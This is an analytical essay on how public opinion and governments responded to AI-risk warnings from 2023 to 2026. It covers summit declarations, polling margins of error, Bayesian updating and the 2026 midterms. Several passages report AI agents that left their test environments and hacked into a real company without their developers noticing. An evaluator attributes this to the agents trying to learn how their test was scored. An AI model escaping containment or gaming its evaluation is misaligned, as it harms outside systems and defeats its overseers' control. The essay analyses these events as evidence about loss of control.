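Governments at first took up the language of the extinction statement. Days after it appeared, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told people worried by the reports that "the government is looking very carefully at this". In November 2023 he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute to test these models, and the US government announced an institute of the same name that week.

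The next meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, still dealt mainly with safety, and 16 AI companies promised there to publish plans for managing severe risks. But the leaders' declaration gave innovation and inclusivity the same weight as safety. France called its summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries signed a statement there on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The signatories commended the earlier summits' work on safety but did not repeat the warning of catastrophe. They then turned to access for poorer countries, the labour market, energy use and competition between companies.

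The United States did not sign the statement. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain did not sign either, but its government said this was because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

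Both institutes lost the word "safety" from their names but kept testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. This roughly fits Downs's expectation that agencies founded during an alarm outlast the attention that produced them. The tone changed more than the institutes' work did, at least in these two countries.

### Why leaders changed their tone

Nobody measured how leaders felt about AI in 2023 or 2025, so the idea that their alarm simply faded rests on timing alone. Whether they were following public opinion depends on which measure is used. Concern about extinction was close to its lowest point when the Paris summit met, but Pew's measure of concern had barely moved since 2023, and the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025. By June, when the US institute was renamed,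 that share was 47% and concern about extinction was rising too, even though American leaders had become more enthusiastic about AI.

Elections explain the American change best. Joe Biden's administration had helped write the Bletchley declaration. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day, and sent his vice-president to the summit with a different message. Elections do not explain the change in Britain or France. Britain elected a Labour government in July 2024, but Labour had promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, so its victory should have made the government's tone more cautious. Emmanuel Macron was president of France throughout.

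Voters gave leaders little reason to keep talking about extinction, even though many took it seriously. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted in May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. Support for regulation is much wider. In April 2026, 75% of Americans told YouGov that AI should be more regulated, but a politician can disappoint people on a subject that does not decide their votes.

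Commercial rivalry fits the events of early 2025 well, as they made AI look like a race that a cautious country could lose. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on some tests, reportedly at far lower cost. A week later Nvidia, the American chipmaker, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. In Paris, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, and Vance warned Europeans against excessive regulation.

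Rivalry predated 2025, however. In November 2023, the same month as the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding European rules for the most general AI models, partly to protect their own companies. France's position already differed from Britain's when the alarm was fresh. The change of host therefore explains some of the apparent change between the two summits, and comparing their closing statements exaggerates how far any one government moved.

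New evidence is the least convincing explanation. The governments at Bletchley had commissioned a scientific review of AI risks, chaired by Bengio, and the resulting *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, less than two weeks before Paris. It reported growing evidence that AI could help with cyberattacks and biological attacks, and continuing disagreement among experts about whether people might lose control of AI. Leaders could still have felt reassured because no catastrophe had followed the warnings of 2023, but that would be a weak reason, since most of the signatories had warned about future systems, not those already in use.

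A new administration explains most of the American shift, and competition for investment explains more of the shift in Europe. But three summits with three different hosts are too few to separate these causes with any confidence.

### Countries where people worry less

In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, a larger share than in any other country. The median across the countries was 34%, and the share in South Korea was 16%.

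The tone of news coverage of AI varies between countries, roughly in line with public concern. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which compared the lessons that news stories draw about AI, found North American coverage more cautionary than coverage elsewhere. Allaham and colleagues found that outlets in India and Israel wrote less about social, economic and environmental harm from AI than outlets in the United States, Britain, Australia and South Africa. In Pew's survey, Indians and Israelis were much less concerned about AI than Americans. The comparison is rough, since the researchers could retrieve the text of fewer than a fifth of the articles they had selected and used only English-language outlets, which many Indians do not read.

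CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for clients, found a similar match between coverage and public attitudes in 19 countries. *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, from Middle East AI News, reports that people in Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea had the highest combined trust in and excitement about AI, and that their domestic media were optimistic. CARMA classed Canada, France, Italy and Japan as anxious. Nearly 60% of European coverage presented AI's risks as medium or high in impact, compared with around 40% in the Middle East and Africa. CARMA reports that public trust in AI worldwide rose from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026. Over the same period, the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in Gallup's polls.

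These matches do not show that cheerful news makes people cheerful, because editors write for readers whose views they know, and editors and readers may be responding to the same conditions. People in a country whose economy has grown quickly through new technology have good reason to expect more benefit from the next one. Confidence in government may also matter. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In that time the share rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans, so Americans' views of regulators partly depend on who holds office.

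Of these cases, China is the one where the state has the most control over the tone of coverage. Van Noort (2024), cited by Biały and colleagues, found that Chinese state-aligned media stressed pride and optimism about AI and almost never mentioned its risks. Van Noort studied CGTN, a state broadcaster aimed mainly at foreign viewers, so the result is better evidence of the image China presents abroad than of what Chinese people watch. Chinese survey respondents may also hesitate to criticise a national priority. Without an independent press or freely given answers for comparison, researchers cannot tell how much of the enthusiasm CARMA recorded comes from the coverage.

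Despite the optimistic tone, Chinese officials endorsed warnings elsewhere. China signed the Bletchley declaration, which refers to catastrophic harm, and the Paris statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

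## The break-ins and the resignation of 2026

The alarm of 2023 began with predictions about systems that nobody had built yet. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that existing models of theirs had left their test environments and entered real computer systems. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into another company. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported for Reuters that neither company knew about it at first.

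On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly, warning that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. The warning reached more than 100 million people overnight. Colleagues still at the company publicly agreed, including the scientist Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. Major AI companies soon called for slower development and greater oversight. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed that news.

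### Two questions with an earlier reading

Pollsters published many questions about AI that autumn, but they had asked only a few of them before in the same words. Two of those allow a direct comparison over 2026.

Reuters and Ipsos had been asking since March whether AI was having a negative or a positive effect on society. In August, 36% said negative. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39% said negative, the highest share so far, while 11% said positive and the other half were unsure or gave no answer.

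Quinnipiac University polls in March and September asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% chose harm, and in September 53% did. The share choosing good was 34% both times. The pollsters described the result as little changed.

These two comparisons cover different events. The August poll probably came after OpenAI's disclosure, since Engagious was already playing an account of the break-in to its focus groups that month. The change from August to September therefore mostly reflects the resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown. Quinnipiac's March poll came before all these events, but job cuts, electricity bills and an election campaign could also have affected the answers over those six months.

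The largest change in Quinnipiac's series came before any company announced a break-in. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%, according to Quinnipiac University's March release. Over the same period, the share expecting more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Quinnipiac detected no further change after the events of the summer and September.

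### The sampling error of a three-point rise

Whether the Reuters/Ipsos rise from 36% to 39% was real depends on how much two polls can differ by chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. Lange's report does not give the August sample size, so I assume it was the same.

The usual measure of chance variation in a poll is the standard error, which for a share *p* of *n* respondents is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For 39% of 1,277 people it is 1.36 percentage points, and for 36% it is 1.34. Chance affects both polls, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of 1.36² + 1.34², or about 1.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of 3.8 points either way.

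The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven. If opinion had not moved, two polls of this size would still differ by three points or more about 12% of the time. Weighting adds to the uncertainty. The margin on the change is just over four points when calculated from the three-point margin that Reuters reported for the September poll, instead of from the formula for a simple random sample. Rounding adds a little more, since the reported 36% and 39% could be as close as 36.4% and 38.6%.

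Three points is still the best single estimate of the change, but the poll was too small to show whether there was a real change. Two samples of about 2,000 would have brought the margin of error on the change down to three points. To have a four in five chance of detecting a true three-point rise, Reuters and Ipsos would have needed about 4,100 people each time.

"Highest since March" adds less evidence of a rise than it seems to. If they asked the question monthly, September's reading was the seventh, and with no real change the latest of seven readings would be the highest about one time in seven.

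Quinnipiac's two-point fall is also uncertain. Its March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, including an allowance for weighting. If the September margin was similar, the margin on the change is about 4.7 points, so a true rise of two points would fit both pollsters' results. A much larger rise would be hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's figures, though a question about daily life may not detect a change that a question about society would.

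If the three-point rise was real and happened only among the 69% who had followed the news, it was about four points in that group. That is far below the twelve-point rise that, as a rough upper estimate, fear might produce just after people see something frightening.

### Near matches on the pace of development

Other autumn polls are similar enough to earlier ones to make a comparison tempting. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow reported on a September survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

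Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's September poll used different questions and panels, so they can't reliably show whether alarm about the pace of AI rose or fell during a year of break-ins and warnings. The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly was 63% in February and 64% in September. But Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also shows that 16% chose "not sure", while almost everyone in the AP-NORC survey gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share fell from 75% to about 65%. In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% in a poll by YouGov and the Economist. All three polls found a large majority who thought AI was moving too fast, and that majority existed before the summer.

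Questions about what companies should do also gave varied results. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad, and 55% said good, 13% said bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In April 2023, most Americans already backed a six-month pause, so the 2026 figures are not evidence that the summer's events created support for slowing or pausing AI development.

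### Questions about extinction

Most of the poll questions closest to Coxon's warning had no earlier results for comparison. In September, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's March release doesn't include that question, only a finding that 80% were concerned about AI in general.

Like YouGov in 2023, Quinnipiac seems to have started asking only once the danger was in the headlines, too late to measure what people thought before.

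Politico's September poll produced the most dramatic headlines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared on the same day and seem to describe the same survey. The Anadolu article reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered the Politico poll two days later. Respondents had reported a belief about risk, but two of the three headlines described it as fear or terror.

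Poll results on extinction varied by 40 points within a few weeks. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, 33% said there was a high risk of AI leading to human extinction (ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026)). The figure was 63% in the coverage of Politico's poll and 73% in Quinnipiac's. The 33% is the closest of the three to a result from before the alarm, when 27% of voters told Jain's pollsters in May and June that extinction was likely. The six-point gap is weak evidence of a rise, because "high risk" and "likely" are different tests and voters differ from adults in general. The 40-point gap between the autumn polls came mostly from wording, and it is far larger than any effect of the news that the repeated questions can show.

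The ABC News survey also asked about less extreme dangers. Of those surveyed, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which is what the companies had just disclosed. Next came the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%). Extinction came last. People were evidently not giving the same gloomy answer to every question, which they would tend to do if a general bad mood were driving their replies.

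The break-ins do not seem to have made autonomous AI the public's main fear. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous agents doing so. But most Americans in the CBS poll worried that models would act on their own to harm people, so many hold both fears.

### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since even if each poll had included just 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be about eight points.

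The timing is less clear because those figures are three years apart. If a quarter of adults are liberal and moderates did not change, the liberal rise would have lifted the national figure four or five points, to around 50%. YouGov's national figure in April 2026 was 45%, about the same as in 2023. So part of the liberal rise may have come after April, perhaps in response to the break-ins or the resignation. Or it may have come earlier, while moderates became less worried.

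Democrats were already more concerned about AI than Republicans before the summer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap on 18–21 September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In the ABC News survey, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

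Democrats and Republicans may have heard about the break-ins from different outlets, and they certainly heard different politicians. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", which gave Republicans a reason to discount them and may have given some Democrats a reason to take them more seriously. If it did, part of the alarm about AI that pollsters recorded was a judgement of Trump. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Testing this would require asking the same people about AI before and after Trump spoke.

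### Whether the change lasted

The available polls end too early to show whether any rise lasted. Roser's round-up of 16 November includes no poll newer than the ABC News survey of 9–13 October. Neither Reuters/Ipsos nor Quinnipiac seems to have published a repeat of its September question by early December.

Repeating the poll might not settle much, because a fall from 39% back to 36% would be as hard to distinguish from chance as the original rise. If Reuters and Ipsos questioned another 1,277 people in December and got 36%, commentators could report either that the alarm had faded or that nothing had changed since August, and the data would be consistent with both.

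The midterm elections on 3 November provide indirect evidence of how much AI mattered to voters. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves at most about three in ten for all other issues, including AI. Eight weeks after Coxon's warning, AI had not become the main concern of most voters.

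AI did affect some contests through data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% had already opposed this and 24% had favoured it. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only these three reasons, so respondents could not cite a fear of losing control of AI.

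### How far evidence should move a belief

A small change in the polls could mean that the public ignored important news or that the news deserved only a small response. Deciding which requires an estimate of how much a careful reader should have changed their mind. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief, provides one.

Suppose that before the summer a reader put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at 10%. They then read about a serious break-in by AI agents, which they think was twice as likely to happen if the danger is real (60%) as if it is not (30%).

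Before hearing of a break-in, a reader might consider 1,000 possible futures equally likely. The danger is real in 100 of them, and a break-in happens in 60 of those. It is not real in the other 900, and a break-in happens in 270 of those. Learning that there was a break-in rules out every future without one. Of the 330 that remain, the danger is real in 60, or about 18%.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The evidence is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so the reader multiplies the first number by two and gets odds of 2 to 9, or a 2 in 11 chance. The multiplier is called the likelihood ratio. The table shows the result for different starting estimates and strengths of evidence.

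| Estimate before the news | Likelihood ratio 1.1 | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 31% |
| 50% | 52% | 67% | 80% |

Two sensible people can therefore judge the same report to be equally strong evidence and still disagree afterwards, because they started with different probabilities. Someone who started at 1% should end at 2% and remain fairly calm.

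The rule also covers quiet periods. In the example, the reader expected a break-in in 330 of 1,000 futures. The danger is real in 40 of the 670 futures without one, so a quiet summer should have lowered the estimate from 10% to 6%. Weighted by how likely each outcome was, the 18% estimate after a break-in and the 6% estimate after a quiet summer average to 10%. A reader who raises their estimate after every incident and never lowers it in between will drift towards certainty whether or not AI is dangerous. Some of the decline in concern about extinction during 2024 may have been a small, reasonable update of this kind.

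Polls would barely show a rise in people's risk estimates from 10% to 18%, since "somewhat concerned" covers both. The public may therefore have changed its estimates sensibly while the poll results stayed the same.

### What the break-ins showed

The likelihood ratio of 2 is only an illustration, and the right figure depends on the claim being judged. The disclosures came close to settling whether current AI agents can break into a real company, because agents had done so. They were also strong evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain its own systems and fail to notice. They were much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction, which would require far more capable systems, a failure of control that people could not reverse, and some route from there to mass death. The break-ins bear mainly on the failure of control.

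A sceptic can argue that such an event was likely whether or not AI will cause human extinction. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, so they had hacking skills and a reason to use them, and software companies have always had security failures. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. On this view, the incident was an ordinary failure of isolation, except that AI agents caused it, and the likelihood ratio for extinction is close to 1.

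People who fear losing control of AI would reply that their argument doesn't depend on malice. They expect a capable system with a narrow goal to cross boundaries that its developers meant it to respect, which is roughly what METR described. The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about how surprising they were. A reader who had trusted test environments to contain AI systems should therefore have changed their mind more than a security specialist who had always expected containment to fail.

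The second company's disclosure should count for less than the first's. If both laboratories build and test their agents in similar ways, a failure at one makes a failure at the other more likely, however large or small the wider danger is. A reader who doubled their odds of that danger after OpenAI's disclosure should therefore not automatically double them again after Anthropic's.

In the ABC News survey, 73% saw a high risk of hacking and 33% a high risk of extinction, which is the order this reasoning would suggest. But without an earlier survey, there is no way to know whether the break-ins caused that order or people already thought hacking was the more likely danger.

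### What the resignation showed

Coxon's warning probably reached more people than the disclosures did, but it contained less new information. Researchers and executives at the leading laboratories had been giving the same warning since 2023, and anyone who knew this would have expected some of them to resign over it eventually.

A made-up example shows how weak the evidence from one resignation can be. Imagine 1,000 researchers at the leading companies, each with a 1 in 500 chance of publicly resigning over extinction risk in a given year if the danger is small, and a 1 in 250 chance if it is large. The probability of at least one such resignation in a year is 86% if the danger is small and 98% if it is large. Although each researcher is twice as likely to resign if the danger is large, the likelihood ratio for seeing at least one resignation is only about 1.14. That would raise a 10% estimate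 of the probability that the danger is large to 11%. Twenty resignations in a month would be much stronger evidence.

Two kinds of reader should have changed their views more. Some people believed that companies talked about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Quitting a job over the danger does not promote the product, so the resignation was evidence of sincerity and removed a reason for these readers to dismiss the earlier warnings, though it was not evidence that the warnings were correct. Others may have suspected that Coxon had seen something inside Anthropic that the public had not. That would make the departure more informative, but readers would still need evidence of what Coxon saw, and a view outsiders had heard for years does not provide it.

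Colleagues read the same research and discuss it every day, so ten of them reaching the same conclusion is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% shows how worried one well-informed scientist is, and it is more useful than an anonymous expression of alarm because others can later check it against events.

Repeated coverage can lead to the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose a reader with a 10% estimate sees one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, then reads four more articles about the same evidence. The estimate should rise to 18% and stay there. If the reader counts each article as new evidence, the odds double five times and the estimate reaches 78%. A story that reaches 100 million people overnight is likely to reach many of them several times, through friends, journalists and politicians, and few will keep track of which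 reports share a source.

The resignation also had a named person, a personal sacrifice and a simple conclusion, which make a message persuasive regardless of its content. In an earlier experiment, stories about an identifiable person raised concern about AI more than other stories did. This gives some reason to expect that people would respond to the resignation more than the evidence warranted. The Reuters/Ipsos figures do not show that they did, since the rise over those weeks was three points, within the four-point margin of error.

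Companies' calls for a slowdown are harder to weigh than either event. A firm's call for limits on its own business is normally more credible because it appears to go against the firm's interests. But a slowdown could also suit companies that are already ahead, worried about lawsuits, or eager for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A careful reader would check whether the companies slowed down voluntarily.

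### How politicians and commentators reacted

The calls for action crossed party lines. Lange names Bernie Sanders, the progressive senator who also proposed a bill to pause AI, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, among those who wanted the federal government to step in. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, said that "we need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place" and asked for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing system.

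Little could happen quickly, because the House of Representatives was in recess until November and the president favoured fast development. Trump argued that a slowdown would give China the advantage, but in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 73% of respondents said it mattered more to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it mattered more to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly under half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Republicans gave more weight to competition than Democrats did.

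Trump's public position changed within weeks. On 29 September he met the heads of several AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, known as the White House Accord. Nobody outside the administration can say how much of that change came from the polls, the companies or the break-ins. Quinnipiac published its September results the day after the meeting, so those results could not have prompted the meeting. Few voters told AP-NORC that one party would handle AI better than the other.

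Some commentators responded instead to news of AI progress. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year Patel had thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

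Patel's forecast was about how soon very capable AI would arrive, and the evidence was about capability. Mathematics is an unusually clear test of capability because others can check a proof. This evidence affects an estimate of the risk of catastrophe only with a further assumption, such as that faster progress leaves less time to make systems safe. A reader who accepts that assumption should worry more after the mathematical results than after Coxon's resignation, even though a headline about a theorem is less frightening than one about the end of humanity.

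## Laws and pledges made in alarmed months

President Trump announced the White House Accord three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the accord's deadlines run into 2027. Any politician who wants to go further and pass a law has to guess whether voters will still back it then, because a single poll taken in an alarmed month cannot show how long their support will last.

Four tests are better for judging whether a policy has durable support. Its support should last after the coverage fades, and it should matter to people when they weigh it against other issues. People should still back it when a pollster states what they would have to give up. It should also appeal to both main parties' voters, so that a change of government does not end it.

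### Support for caution before the autumn of 2026

The 73% who put safe development ahead of a national lead made headlines in September, for instance in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Nine months earlier, before the break-ins and the resignation, *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) found, on a similar question, that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The questions differ, so the two results do not show that support for caution fell. But the preference was already common in December 2025, so the autumn's alarm cannot have created it.

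The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, lists an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and a March 2026 poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that it needed to slow down. Concern about extinction fell by ten points and recovered between those dates, but polls on slowing down were too infrequent to show whether support for it did the same.

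Only one policy question in the autumn polls allows a direct comparison. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 72% of Quinnipiac's September respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. In March the figures were 65% and 24%. The margin of error on the change is about four and a half points, so opposition probably grew. Over the same six months, expectations of harm from AI in daily life barely changed, which suggests that electricity bills or local campaigns did more to raise opposition than the break-ins.

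### Naming a price

In Quinnipiac University's most quoted result on policy, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The question is a weaker test of support than it sounds, because 77% in the same poll said companies should slow down or stop developing powerful AI, and for them a slowdown is a reason to support the standards.

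The result still gives some evidence about whether people would accept a trade-off. Even if all of the 77% who asked for a slowdown backed the standards, at least nine points of the 86% must have come from the other 23%. So at least about two in five of the people who had not asked for a slowdown were willing to accept one. The Reuters/Ipsos question also involved a trade-off, because it asked people to rank a national lead below safety, but few people want to tell a pollster that they are against developing something "safely and responsibly".

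Neither question included a cost to respondents. The Politico poll on data centres did, and more than a third of those who supported a local centre withdrew their support if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill. According to RealClearPolling, 29% of respondents in that poll named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, and 21% named job losses.

In this case the cost came from building AI, so it made people less friendly to the industry. A safety law could have the opposite effect if it raised the price of AI services that people use, or delayed a medical product they were waiting for. The data-centre answers show how little it takes to change minds, but not how many of the 86% would still support the standards if complying with them cost each household $5 a month.

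Polls on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most powerful AI models, come closest to testing whether support for an AI law holds once people hear its drawbacks. Polls for the AI Policy Institute, which favours tighter rules, found large majorities for the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, commissioned a poll that warned voters of heavy fines for small start-ups and of companies leaving the state. That poll found more voters against the bill than in favour. Neither side was trying to write a neutral question, and the warning about start-ups was disputed. Even so, support that falls from a majority to a minority when opponents describe the bill has not passed that test.

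### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Before and after the elections of 3 November 2026, pollsters asked in several ways how much AI mattered to people's votes. *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"* (Kim, 2026), a South Korean report on a CNN poll, gives the highest figure. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) gives the lowest, from the Republican polling firm Cygnal.

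| What people said | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI and data centres will be a very important factor in the midterms | CNN, in Kim | 64% of registered voters |
| Data centres were a major factor | CBS News exit polls | Over half of voters |
| AI is among the most important issues for their vote | AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | 35% of adults |
| Data-centre construction is extremely important to their vote | Gallup, in EconoTimes | 30% of registered voters |
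| AI is one of their top two issues | Jain's poll, May and June | 6% of registered voters |
| AI drove their vote | Cygnal, in Mills | 1% |

Fewer people name AI when a question makes them choose between issues. In the AP-NORC survey, people could name as many issues as they liked, and 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. That is an average of more than three issues per person from these five alone, so respondents could name AI without leaving out another issue. Cygnal's question was closer to the choice a voter makes in the polling booth, and almost nobody chose AI.

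The same Cygnal respondents still wanted action. Asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after winning, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Jain's poll found the same combination in the spring, when most voters who thought extinction likely did not rank AI among their top issues.

Journalists who argued that AI had swung the elections relied mostly on who lost. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were boosters. That figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, and it was a bad year for Republicans, so most of the losers would have been friendly to data centres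 even if AI had not influenced any votes.

Individual races are no clearer. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned hard against data centres. But Greg Abbott, the Republican who lost in Texas, had also become more sceptical of them as the election approached, as had Josh Shapiro, the Democrat re-elected in Pennsylvania. According to CBS News, most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted for Republican candidates. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that well-funded groups supporting faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, which at least suggests that money could not overcome the public's dislike of AI.

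Local ballot measures are better evidence because voters decide on the policy alone. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 measures put to voters on 3 November, and the side against development won 40. Voters approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among others. They rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for large developments.

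The places that held these votes were unusual. By Bonatesta's breakdown, 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and a town usually holds such a vote because a company wants to build there or residents have organised against it. Nine of the measures were non-binding. Still, a developer has to obey a ban, even on an issue that drives 1% of votes and that candidates can safely ignore. Opposition to data centres therefore passes the salience test in towns that can vote on them directly, but mostly fails it in races for Congress.

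### Where the parties agree

Republicans and Democrats give similar answers when pollsters ask about goals. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute's poll statements are easy to agree with, but a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found the parties close on risk, with 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans considering AI at least somewhat risky for society.

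Democrats and Republicans differ more on how serious the danger is and what the government should do. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov in September that the risks of AI were very serious. In the CNN poll, 85% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Both figures are clear majorities, so regulation passes the agreement test for now.

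The trend is less reassuring. Republicans are no longer the more concerned party in Pew's surveys, and since 2023 worry about extinction has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. In July, YouGov found that 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 12 points. In AP-NORC's September survey, the gap on a similar question was about 25 points. Some of that difference comes from the wording, since few people in the second survey declined to give an opinion, but a wider gap is also what one would expect after the president called warnings about AI a hoax.

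A widening gap in concern could make support for a law depend on which party passes it. Confidence in the government to regulate AI has already shifted this way in Pew's surveys, falling among Democrats and rising among Republicans as the White House changed hands. Voters do not yet clearly trust one party more on AI, though. In an April poll, Fox News (2026) found that 51% trusted Democrats more and 46% trusted Republicans more, a difference within the margin of error.

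Voters also disagree on who should write the rules. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, so a bill that gives the job to any one of them would go against most voters' preference.

### The thermostatic model

Suppose that Congress passes an AI law and the share of Americans who want the government to do more then drops by 30 points. Opponents would say that the public had changed its mind. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien showed in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) why that need not be true. A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than the chosen temperature, and stops calling when the room warms up, though the chosen temperature is the same as before. Wlezien's model of public opinion is

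R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy that people prefer, P is the level they have, and R is their relative preference, meaning how much more (or, if negative, how much less) they want. Wlezien applied it to American government spending and found that after spending on defence rose, fewer people asked for more of it.

Pollsters can rarely measure the level of policy people prefer (P*). They ask whether the government is doing too much or too little, and the answers depend on the gap between preferred and current policy (R). In a hypothetical example, 100 voters each have a preferred strictness for AI rules, from 0 to 10. Twenty prefer 2, thirty prefer 4, thirty prefer 6 and twenty prefer 8, so the average is 5. Current rules are at 3, so 80 voters say the government should do more.

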